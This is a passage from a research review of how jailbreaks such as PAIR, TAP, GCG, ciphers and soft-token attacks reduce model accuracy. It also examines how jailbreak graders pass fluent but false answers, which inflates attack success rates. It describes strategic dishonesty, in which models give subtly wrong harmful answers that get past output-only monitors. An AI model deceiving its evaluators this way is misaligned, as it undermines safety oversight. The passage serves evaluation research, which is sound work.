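For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a baseline accuracy of 93.9% on GSM8K. Suppose an attack gets it to answer 600 of 1,000 problems, 420 of them correctly. The jailbroken accuracy is 420/600, or 70%, so the tax is (93.9 − 70) / 93.9, or about 25%. The attacker has correct answers to only 42% of all the problems, but most of the gap between that and the baseline comes from the 400 refusals, which the attack's success rate already reflects.

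The same tax can mean different things on different tests. The 70B model's baseline on the WMDP questions is 79.2%. If an attack reduced it to guessing among the four options, it would still score about 25%, a tax of 68%. GSM8K has no options to guess from, so a model that lost all its ability there would have a tax close to 100%. A 60% tax on WMDP would therefore mean that the model had lost most of what it knew about biology, while a 60% tax on GSM8K would leave it able to solve more than a third of the maths problems.

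The measured tax is also less reliable for attacks that seldom work. Many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded on fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions in one setup. If those were mostly easy questions, comparing the jailbroken model's score on them with the original model's average over all 1,000 would understate the loss. Comparing the two models on the same questions would solve this.

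### From almost no loss to 92%

The table shows the paper's results for several attacks on Llama 3.1 70B when a standing instruction made the model refuse. The result for the fine-tuning attack also held when the model had been fine-tuned to refuse.

| Attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| An added instruction that cancels the refusal | None on biology or GSM8K |
| Fine-tuning that reverses the refusal | Little on either |
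| Many-shot prompting | Little on either |
| MultiJail, which translates the prompt | More than 40% on the hardest MATH problems |
| TAP, in which another model rewrites the prompt | More than 40% on the hardest MATH problems |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | 91% on GSM8K, more than 80% on the hardest MATH problems |

The largest loss of maths accuracy in the paper is 92%. PAIR causes a 91% loss, so a model that normally solves 94 problems in 100 solves about eight. The refusals themselves can't have caused this loss, since the cancelling instruction restored all of the model's accuracy.

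The mistakes can be hard to spot without redoing the calculation. One problem asked how much more one worker earned than another after several raises, and the model correctly answered 20 kilograms for the harmless version. After a many-shot jailbreak, it gave detailed working for the harmful version but misapplied some of the raises and answered 7.

Rewriting attacks may reduce accuracy so much partly because the rewriting drops or garbles part of the question. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, to change only the text around the question. TAP still reduced accuracy a lot. But the rewriting model was the fairly small GPT-4o-mini, which may not always have followed the instruction, so the drop doesn't prove that the attacked model's reasoning got worse.

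An attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. GCG and TAP had similar success rates on GSM8K but very different effects on accuracy. TAP caused one of the larger losses, so GCG's was presumably much smaller. Most attacks reduced the 405B model's accuracy about as much as the 8B model's. Harder problems didn't consistently lead to larger losses, and PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy more on GSM8K than on harder competition maths problems. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to over 99% of the reworded problems, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

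### Stronger Claude models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller accuracy losses in stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic and aren't the *AdvPrefix* team, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, including 19 that hide text in a cipher. The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology, and were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them.

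The table compares the weakest model with the strongest configuration. Each cell gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks. The benchmarks are ordered by how much reasoning helps, from least to most.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
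| VCT (text questions) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Most of the Opus loss comes from CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark its average loss would be about 3.5%. CloningScenarios appears to have only 33 questions, since the models' scores on it without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33.

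This measure differs slightly from the jailbreak tax of Nikolić and colleagues because it includes any questions that the model failed to answer. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for answers and kept the best score, both with and without a jailbreak. An attacker with no answer key wouldn't know which way to use. But the researchers chose one way for a whole benchmark, which inflates the scores far less than picking the best of many attempts at each question would.

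Jailbreaks seemed to impair reasoning more than recall. To measure how much each benchmark depends on reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' best scores with their scores when they had to answer immediately. The difference was 1 percentage point on WMDP-Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their normal accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 generally lost more accuracy on benchmarks that needed more reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), while Haiku 4.5 lost about the same amount on every benchmark. The researchers call the link between reasoning and accuracy loss suggestive, because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in length and subject.

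Jailbreaks also lowered performance in a preliminary test on longer tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals did 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating to other agents. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and some may be due to how the researchers adapted the jailbreaks to long tasks.

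### Why the studies disagree about stronger models

Larger models didn't have a lower tax in the 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, but more capable models clearly had a lower tax in the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. The two studies tested almost entirely different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that can be built without another language model, which excludes PAIR and TAP, the attacks that had a high tax in the earlier study. Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers.

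A model has to decode a ciphered question before it can answer it, and stronger models are better at decoding. In transcripts from GPQA Diamond, decoding success correlated closely with answering correctly (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Stronger models have no such advantage when rewriting a prompt has removed a number needed to answer it.

Neither explanation applies to soft tokens appended to a question, because the question stays readable and complete. The studies' results on model size are therefore weak evidence about whether a larger model would lose less accuracy under an embedding-space attack.

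### The case for a small tax

The main argument that embedding-space attacks reduce accuracy only slightly is that the model still has the whole question and can answer it in plain language. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models reason badly when they have to write their working in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. Soft tokens don't impose a constraint like this.

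Embedding-space attacks also add very little to the prompt. Among the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69), and the median jailbreak added more than 4,000. Schwinn and colleagues mostly used between one and 20 soft tokens, and the longer attack in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* used only 80.

GCG, the text attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues developed, is the closest comparison because it has the same objective as most soft-token attacks. In the 2026 study, it reduced accuracy by almost nothing on any model, including Haiku 4.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers took the GCG suffixes from an existing collection instead of optimising them against Claude, and the questions were harmless. Accuracy may have held up only because the suffixes had no effect on the models. The apparently small loss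 of accuracy in the 2025 study is better evidence, because there GCG had to overcome a refusal.

Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking effort under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, another optimised attack in the 2026 study. In a test on Sonnet 4.5, the attack's more effective strings did no more damage than its weaker ones (correlation −0.07). But the attack targets a separate classifier that screens Claude's conversations, so Claude can ignore the added text. Soft tokens can't work that way, because they have to change the behaviour of the model that answers.

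Evidence from inside models suggests that refusal and knowledge are separable. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) describes removing the internal direction most associated with refusal from six models with 8B to 32B parameters. Their accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and four of the six scored slightly higher. OpenAI's "plus one" attack on multiplication also suggests this separation, although its targets included the model's own working.

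### The case for a large tax

Soft tokens are unlike anything in a model's training data. In the 2026 study, the perplexity of a jailbroken prompt didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost, which is somewhat reassuring about unusual inputs in general. But those prompts all consisted of real tokens. A soft token has no perplexity, because the model assigns probabilities only to real tokens.

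Altering embeddings can itself reduce accuracy. For example, the drop that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score would be a jailbreak tax of about 21%, though the model wasn't refusing those questions. Other attacks leave most answers intact but ruin a few. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the embeddings of a harmless passage so that Qwen3 8B would later give a chosen recommendation. With 12 of the 18 altered passages, every reply to six unrelated questions was as good as normal, but four others led to at least one reply that a language-model judge scored zero. The judge compared replies with the unattacked model's and had no answer key.

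Schwinn and colleagues saw overfitting in their own attacks. Overfitting could reduce accuracy further, so the loss of accuracy measured at one attack strength might not apply to a stronger attack.

Changing a model's internals also harms reasoning more than recall. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing a refusal direction from four reasoning models generally lowered their scores on competition maths, GPQA Diamond and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. In the MMLU test that found almost no loss, the models could write at most four tokens per answer. A small disturbance may not change which letter a model picks, but it has many chances to cause an error in a long calculation.

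The target response itself could also reduce accuracy. An opening such as "Sure, the answer is" makes the model answer before it has done any working. In Zhu and colleagues' tests without any jailbreak, models averaged 78.5% on GPQA Diamond with the best way of asking, but 53.7% when they had to answer immediately, which is equivalent to a jailbreak tax of about 32%. On WMDP-Bio, the equivalent tax was barely 1%. An opening such as "Sure, here is how to solve it" would let the model work through the problem first.

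Model size is a weaker reason to expect soft tokens to reduce accuracy a lot. Researchers have mostly tested them on models below 15B parameters, and the weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, lost the most accuracy under other jailbreaks. But much of that loss came from ciphers it couldn't decode, and GCG barely reduced its accuracy.

A lightly optimised attack that leaves the question unchanged probably reduces accuracy only slightly on recall questions. The loss is likely to be larger on problems with many steps, or when the optimisation continues long after the model has stopped refusing. This is a guess based on related attacks, and a single direct measurement could overturn it.

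### The missing experiment

The direct test would repeat Nikolić and colleagues' design using soft tokens. Che and colleagues have done two parts of this separately. Their biology test measured accuracy, but it used unlearned models and the attack did not target an affirmative opening. They also ran the embedding attack on nine other Llama 3 8B models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, but scored compliance without an answer key.

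To combine the two, researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model to refuse school maths and a harmless recall subject such as geography. Fine-tuning is better than a standing instruction because real safety training also changes the weights. They would then fit universal soft tokens to one set of questions, using a target that contains no answers and leaves room for working, and test them on another set. The main comparisons would be:

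| Model | Added to the question | What its accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | The baseline |
| Original | Random vectors of the same size | The damage from unfamiliar input |
| Original | The fitted soft tokens | The damage from the attack with no refusal to overcome |
| Refusing | The fitted soft tokens | The jailbreak tax |
| Refusing, then fine-tuned to answer again | Nothing | Whether learning to refuse destroyed any ability |

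If the fitted soft tokens lower the original model's accuracy as much as the refusing model's, the tokens themselves cause the loss. If they lower only the refusing model's accuracy, part of the refusal may still be interfering with its answers.

Each comparison would need several attack strengths, for example 1, 5, 20 and 80 soft tokens, with other aspects of strength held fixed. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) already uses the number of soft tokens to measure how far a model is from being able to do a task. But it fits the tokens to the task itself, and doing that here could teach the model the maths.

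Besides grading a single answer per question, the researchers should report the share of questions answered alongside the tax and separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) did the latter on MMLU by having GPT-4.1 extract the chosen letter from each reply, so that a jailbreak's effect on formatting wouldn't count as a loss of accuracy.

A thousand questions would be enough to detect a fairly small drop in accuracy. At an accuracy of 94%, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. If the attack got answers to only 200 of the questions, the margin would be more than 3 points, and the test could easily miss a drop of a few per cent. Running the test on an 8B and a 70B version of the same model would also show whether model size affects the drop when the model has nothing to decode.

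## Can graders tell correct harmful content from convincing nonsense?

Most graders can't reliably tell a correct harmful answer from a convincing wrong one, because they check whether the model complied, not whether its answer is accurate. Graders that look up claims do somewhat better, but the most thorough one still passed 42% of a set of answers that were meant to contain errors. Embedding-space attacks make grading harder because a single attack can produce dozens of outputs, and it counts as a success if the grader mistakenly passes even one.

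### From refusal phrases to rubrics

Phrase-matching, the simplest grader, tests only whether the model refused. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often phrase-matching is right when it counts an answer as harmful. Human experts judged 90 of 200 answers to harmful requests to be genuinely harmful. The researchers compared those verdicts with the results from phrase-matching, HarmBench's classifier and their own system, BabyBLUE, which also checks facts.

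| Grader | Answers passed | Genuinely harmful among them | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching | 95 | 40 (42%) | 50 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 110 | 70 (64%) | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 (86%) | 22 |

The percentages are each grader's precision, the share of its passes that were correct. Phrase-matching did slightly worse than chance, since 95 answers picked at random would have included about 43 harmful ones. HarmBench's classifier, which tests relevance, did much better, but more than a third of its passes were wrong.

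Rubric graders use a language model to score answers on a list of qualities. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, scores whether an answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. Vague answers get low marks even if they are relevant, but the rubric doesn't score whether an answer is true. "Bake the bread at 120 °C for 35 minutes" is as specific as the same sentence with 220 °C, and a grader without knowledge of baking would rate both as equally convincing.

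Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, worked on a different weakness. Jailbreaks often surround an answer with disclaimers, role-play and other filler, which can throw a grader off. JailMeter splits the answer into chunks, and a language model extracts the ones that address the request. The system then scores the extract and keeps revising it for as long as the score rises, up to a fixed number of rounds:

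quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

β sets the penalty for filler. In the last step, a language model judges whether the extract fully answers the request. The paper calls the extract "evidence", but it contains only the jailbroken model's words, so it can't confirm that the answer is true.

To compare graders, the JailMeter researchers ran 11 jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini with 60 harmful questions. They removed the refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers, counting an answer as a success if it was clear, on topic and complete. The published scores imply that 73 answers (22%) met that standard, so most answers failed even when the model didn't refuse.

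There were so few successes that a grader could miss them all and still have fairly high accuracy. Llama Guard, a classifier that detects policy violations, recognised none of the 73 successes but had an accuracy of 77.9% because it correctly rejected all the failures. HarmBench's classifier had an accuracy of 80.3% and a precision of 53%. JailMeter had an accuracy of 97.3% and a precision of 93%, but the labels followed its own definition of success, which gave it an advantage. It also scored 100% on a hundred GPT-4 answers to harmless instructions, but that set contained no failures, so a grader that passed everything would have scored the same.

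*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that graders lacked criteria specific to each request. Its method has people write guidelines for what a good answer to each question should contain, and a language model check the answer against them. Wu and colleagues report that this reduces the variance between graders by at least 76%. Graders can agree and still be wrong, but a guideline can include facts that a general rubric can't, such as the right oven temperature for a recipe. *JailMeter* argues that fixed guidelines can be too restrictive for open-ended questions. For example, a guideline that requires dried yeast would fail a good sourdough recipe.

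### Malicious tone without the facts

In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders respond to facts or to tone. They wrote 50 harmful question-and-answer pairs based on real sources. They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the factual content with fabrications, but kept the malicious wording at the beginning and end of each answer. They graded 100 answers at each level, using five published grading prompts on each of four models.

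The graders passed an average of 76% of the answers that had no real facts left, across the 20 combinations of prompt and model. With the JailbreakBench prompt, every model passed between 98% and 100% of them. Removing a quarter to three quarters of the facts lowered the pass rates only slightly.

The grader's verdicts depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. Qwen 2.5 32B passed 95% of the fact-free answers with one prompt and none with another. Passing none isn't necessarily a good result, because a grader that rejects nearly everything would do the same. Yan and colleagues found that verdicts differed between prompts even for answers whose facts were all intact.

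Many grading prompts ask whether an answer is harmful or breaks a policy. A malicious answer that is made up may do both, so a grader that passes it is applying the prompt correctly. Researchers make a mistake when they treat the resulting success rate as a measure of dangerous knowledge.

A better prompt might not fix the problem, because the grader may not know the facts either. Yan and colleagues gave the same four models true-or-false statements about drugs, weapons and fraud. The models answered 62% to 67% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A grader that relied on its memory would therefore miss many errors, even if told to look for them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current graders probably know more.

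### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Some errors come from training the model to be harmless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless in practice, which it calls strategic dishonesty. If bread recipes were forbidden, such a model might write a complete and confident recipe that puts the yeast in boiling water, which kills it.

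The tendency varied unpredictably, even between models from the same family, and the researchers found no apparent cause. More capable models produced more convincing false answers, which got past every output-only monitor the researchers tested. A high ASR on such a model could therefore mean that its answers contain dangerous information or that they are convincing but false.

Linear probes did detect the dishonest answers. These probes are simple classifiers of a model's activations, similar to the classifiers used in the SCAV attack. Panfilov and colleagues confirmed that their probes worked on datasets with checkable outcomes. They also used the probes' directions to steer the models' behaviour.

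Researchers who run embedding-space attacks already have access to the activations, so they could add a probe with little extra work. They would have to retest the probe under attack, though, because soft tokens change its input activations.

A model could also remain strategically dishonest under an embedding-space attack. Forcing it to begin with "Sure, here is" rules out an open refusal, but it can still give a deliberately wrong answer. This is probably a smaller concern for the 7B to 13B models used in most soft-token experiments, because more capable models are better at strategic dishonesty.

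### Checking the facts step by step

Mei and colleagues use the term "hallucination" for an answer that passes as a jailbreak but would be no use to the attacker. In their examples, the answer argues against the request, goes off topic, gets the facts wrong or makes no sense. BabyBLUE tries to detect all of these. It first runs HarmBench's classifier, then uses a language model without safety training to reason about whether the answer is harmful. It checks the answers that pass for coherence and for use of the details in the request. The coherence check adjusts perplexity to penalise repeated sentences, which would otherwise score well.

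BabyBLUE's last stage depends on the subject. It runs computer code in an isolated environment to see whether the code works, compares claims about chemistry and biology with reference answers from human experts, and scores harassment for toxicity.

In one pair of examples, the answers responded to a request for a specific temperature. One gave no figure and the other gave a wrong one. Phrase-matching passed both answers, but BabyBLUE rejected them.

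The stricter checks cut success rates a lot. On 100 new or revised requests, a version of the GCG text attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B 51% of the time according to phrase-matching, 28% according to HarmBench's classifier and 9% according to BabyBLUE. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 70%, 57% and 31%. The BabyBLUE rates combine all its checks, so they don't show how many answers failed because of false facts. If BabyBLUE has no reference answer for a request, it relies on a language model's own knowledge, which is where the graders in Yan and colleagues' test were weak.

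SEAV, the grader that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, looks the facts up instead. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the answer into steps and keeps the original wording.
2. It searches the web for each step and marks the step as verified, true but irrelevant, or unverified.
3. It shuffles the steps, works out which ones have to come before which, and checks the answer's order against that.
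4. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 for how well someone could follow the instructions. A score above 0.25 counts as a success.

To test this, Wu and colleagues took 154 answers from an experiment by Panfilov and colleagues. The experiment gave more than 80 models multiple-choice questions in which one option was a deliberately flawed answer to a harmful request. Wu and colleagues used results from 25 of the models and kept only cases where the model chose the flawed answer. Every grader in the table ran on Gemini 3 Flash. JADES, one of the graders they compared, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each.

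| Grader | Flawed answers passed |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking against Wikipedia | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 57.8% |
| The same, with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

Access to a search engine made almost no difference to the simple grader, and fact-checking didn't help JADES. SEAV's advantage therefore seems to come from checking each step separately. But the underlying model may matter even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GLM-5, SEAV passed only 18.2% of the flawed answers, 24 percentage points fewer than with Gemini. The gap between SEAV and the simple grader was 15 points.

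Nobody checked the flaws in each answer. A model might choose the dishonest option but still produce something usable, or make an error that doesn't matter. SEAV and StrongREJECT may therefore have been right to pass some of these answers. The ranking of the graders is more reliable than the percentages.

On 262 other answers with human labels, SEAV recognised 97.4% of the successes with a precision of 85.7%, so it isn't simply a stricter grader. StrongREJECT performed about equally well there, recognising all of the successes with a precision of 84.7%. It may have done so much worse on the flawed answers partly because they were more detailed, and StrongREJECT gives higher marks for specific answers. A separate check rated 85.7% of the flawed answers as detailed enough to act on, compared with 44.6% of the human-labelled ones.

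StrongREJECT was far too strict in the *JailMeter* comparison. With GPT-4o mini as the scoring model, it identified only 25.7% of the successful attacks. Papers use StrongREJECT with different underlying models and pass marks, so their success rates may not be comparable.

SEAV was also much better at detecting steps in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of 137 wikiHow procedures. Each grader passed 99.3% of the originals. When the new order broke a dependency between steps, StrongREJECT passed 98.5% and SEAV passed 38.7%.

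Wu and colleagues then regraded multi-step answers that existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 51.0% of 51 answers from JailbreakBench, 34.7% of 49 from WildGuardMix and 22.1% of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of 77 from JailbreakQR. The JailbreakBench figure is based on only 51 answers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 37% to 65%.

These rejections conflict with the benchmarks' labels but don't prove those labels wrong. All three human annotators had judged the JailbreakBench answers successful. Their verdict and SEAV's may both be correct, since an answer can comply fully with a request and still contain instructions that don't work.

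SEAV relies on web search, so it might mark a correct step as unverified if the step is too obscure for any public page to confirm. This matters for dangerous subjects because SEAV could reject the rare answer that gives a reader a real advantage. Such answers are the top level of the quality scale, which none of these graders tests.

| Grader | Highest level it tests | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
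| Phrase-matching | Non-refusal | Gibberish with no apology in it |
| HarmBench's classifier | Relevance | An on-topic answer with false facts |
| StrongREJECT | Relevance, plus detail | A detailed and confident false answer |
| JailMeter | Relevance, plus completeness | A complete but false answer |
| GuidedBench | Depends on the guidelines | Errors that the guidelines don't cover |
| BabyBLUE | Factual correctness, on some subjects | Errors that the reference answers don't cover |
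| SEAV | Operational validity, in part | True but vague steps, such as "bake until done" |

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest study to check graders against human judgment on responses from attacked models. The researchers attacked four open-weight models of 1B to 32B parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. All five attacks used ordinary text. They included GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a request with randomly changed characters.

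A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT graded the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of the answers it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

The paper reports 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages appear to be swapped, since its counts are 1,437 harmful (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless (78.4%). The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that labels became less common from 1 to 5. If so, nearly four in five of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged did not reach even partial compliance.

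A precision of 21.6% sounds like a broken grader, but precision also depends on how rare real successes are:

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the share of all answers that are harmful, r is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In Wu and colleagues' test on 262 human-labelled answers, about 45% were harmful. StrongREJECT flagged all of those and about 14% of the harmless ones, so its precision was about 85%. If only 4% of the answers had been harmful, the same r and f would have given a precision of about 22%. Best-of-N produces thousands of answers, most of them failed, so the rarity of harmful answers could by itself explain much of the drop. The audit can't show whether it does, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT rejected.

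The researchers next tested four other graders, including HarmBench's classifier, on 2,746 of the labelled answers. Half were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The graders' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), and moving the pass mark didn't help. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a grader called JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

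The comparison with a coin flip applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That set excluded obvious refusals, and its harmless answers were all ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Another grader that relies on similar cues would flag almost everything in the set and be right about half the time, but it would score much higher on a normal mix of answers. Poor performance on the flagged answers still matters because published success rates count them as successes.

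The researchers labeled an answer harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its facts were wrong or its code wouldn't run. At most 21.6% of the flagged answers were therefore both compliant and correct, and the true share is probably lower.

Using several graders is less of a safeguard than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. One grader was right on 54% of answers overall, but on only 17% of those that all the others had misjudged. Requiring two graders to agree, as Li and colleagues did when they reran the soft-token attack, removes mistakes that only one of them makes but not the ones they share.

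The researchers correct an attack's success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the grader's precision for that attack. An attack with an ASR of 80% and a precision of 25% would have a corrected ASR of 20%. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it.

They also looked at whether answers became more harmful as the optimisation continued. The human ratings stayed roughly flat, and the answers didn't become easier to grade. StrongREJECT had already filtered out most refusals, so the ratings couldn't show the change from refusal to compliance, as they acknowledge. But the flat ratings do support Beyer and colleagues' finding that more optimisation mostly overcomes refusals and doesn't make the resulting answers more harmful.

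The audit didn't include any embedding-space attacks, so its precision figures can't be used to correct their success rates. It also left out models hardened with circuit breakers, whose garbled text the researchers expect to make grading even harder.

### How false positives add up over an embedding-space attack

A grader reads the request and the answer but not the soft tokens, so the soft tokens can't affect it directly. But they can make a model write text unlike anything in the grader's training data, such as loops or refusals in another language. If the graded text includes the target opening, every answer starts with a sign of compliance that the attacker put there. If researchers stop the output after 100 tokens, as Schwinn and colleagues did, JailMeter and SEAV would fail many answers just for being unfinished.

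The number of outputs is probably a bigger problem. Suppose researchers attack a model that refuses to give bread recipes. They make 100 requests and save 20 outputs for each. The attack works on 30 of the requests, producing five good recipes and 15 bad ones each time. On the other 70 requests, all 20 outputs are bad. The grader passes 80% of the good recipes and 5% of the bad ones, and its mistakes are independent.

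At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one mistaken pass in 20 is 64%, so the grader records about 45 false successes on the 70 failed requests. It also records nearly all 30 real successes, so the cumulative ASR is about 75% instead of 30%.

Multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision doesn't fully correct this. The grader passes about 120 good outputs and 92 bad ones, so its precision is 56% and the corrected ASR is 42%, which is still too high. The good outputs are concentrated in 30 requests, while the mistaken passes are spread over all 100, so each mistake is more likely to make a failed request count as a success.

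*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at one. In the bread example, that works well:

| Outputs that must pass | Real successes counted | False successes counted | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 30 | 45 | 75% |
| At least 2 of 20 | 30 | 18 | 48% |
| At least 3 of 20 | 29 | 5 | 34% |

The improvement depends on the mistakes being independent, but outputs from the same optimisation often resemble one another. If the grader passes one fluent but off-topic answer, it may also pass 19 near-copies, and requiring three passes would not help. Such repeated mistakes would affect fewer requests, though. If the grader always made the same decision about every bad output for a given request, only 5% of the 70 failed requests would count as successes, and the reported ASR would be between about 32% and 34%, depending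 on the rule.

The grader's error rate on published attacks is uncertain. In the expert check by Mei and colleagues, HarmBench's classifier labeled 40 of the 110 answers that weren't genuinely harmful as harmful. If it made independent mistakes at that rate, it would mislabel at least one of 20 worthless outputs more than 99.9% of the time. The 100% cumulative attack success rate that Schwinn and colleagues reported with this classifier is therefore weak evidence on its own.

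Results based on one answer per request, such as Schwinn and Geisler's 52% to 57% on the hardened models, are more informative because grading mistakes can't accumulate over several attempts. Schwinn and Geisler's manual check suggests a lower error rate than Mei and colleagues found, but the sample was too small to rule out the 5% in the bread example.

All these error rates measure how often graders misjudge compliance. The false positive rate is likely to be much higher if factually wrong answers count as false positives, because graders passed 76% of Yan and colleagues' fact-free answers. At that rate, an attack would have a high measured success rate with just one output per request, even if hardly any of its answers were correct.

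Running SEAV on every output would help, but it is slow and expensive. Wu and colleagues put it at about $200 and nine hours for 1,000 answers processed one at a time. At that rate, grading an attack on 200 requests with 20 outputs each would cost about $800 and take 36 hours. Wu and colleagues suggest running a cheaper grader first and using SEAV only on ambiguous or high-risk answers, though they haven't tested this. This would save money, but any correct answer that the cheaper grader confidently rejected would never reach SEAV.

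Researchers could also measure the grader's error rate on outputs from the attack itself. A soft-token test of the jailbreak tax would produce answers to harmless questions that have an answer key. The researchers could have the grader judge those answers without the key, then compare its verdicts with the key to count how many wrong answers it passes, both for single outputs and for the best of 20.

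## What does a high attack success rate say about dangerous capability?

A high attack success rate (ASR) is evidence that an attack can stop a model from refusing. It is evidence of dangerous capability only if the answers are also correct and complete, their content came from the model, and they give the user something that a search engine would not. An attack could have an ASR near 100% even if the model can produce almost no accurate information about a dangerous subject.

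### From a flagged answer to a capable model

Drawing a conclusion about capability from the success rate requires several further claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The table uses an invented example in which researchers attack a model that refuses to give bread recipes. They make 100 requests and grade one answer to each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| The grader flagged the answer | The grader's verdicts | 100 |
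| The model really complied | People's verdicts on outputs from this attack | 60 |
| The answer is correct and complete | An answer key, or bakers who check the whole recipe | 30 |
| The knowledge came from the model | The same attack on a model that never learned to bake, which gets 3 right | 27 |
| The answer adds to what the user could get elsewhere | A comparison with people who have only a search engine | 1 |

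The first three rows are a multiplication:

share answered correctly = ASR × grader precision × correctness of the compliant answers

0.30 = 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.50

The percentages have to come from the same attack on the same model, because grader precision varies between attacks. When the ASR is below 100%, the product leaves out any correct answers that the grader rejected. If the researchers had graded 20 outputs per request and kept the best, 30% would mean only that, for 30% of requests, at least one of the 20 outputs contained a correct recipe.

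The next step is to compare the 30% with how often the same model is right when it doesn't refuse. If it gets 50 of the 100 recipes right, its accuracy is the same as in the 60 compliant answers, half of which were right. The attack then probably didn't make the answers it forced any worse, and the model is just mediocre at recipes. If it gets 90 right, the ASR is still 100%, but about 54 of the 60 compliant answers should have been correct, so the attack has ruined many of them.

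### As a measure of policy failure

If a developer has decided a model must never help with some kind of request, any compliant answer is a policy failure, as Wu and colleagues argue. In the bread example, the policy failure rate is 60%, which includes recipes with the wrong oven temperature as well as good ones.

A high attack success rate is evidence of dangerous capability only if the requests violate the developer's policy, and many benchmark requests don't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had categorized as prohibited political activities. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that no universal definition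 of harm exists. They recommend testing how hard it is to push a model away from what its developer intended, using requests that nearly all developers consider harmful.

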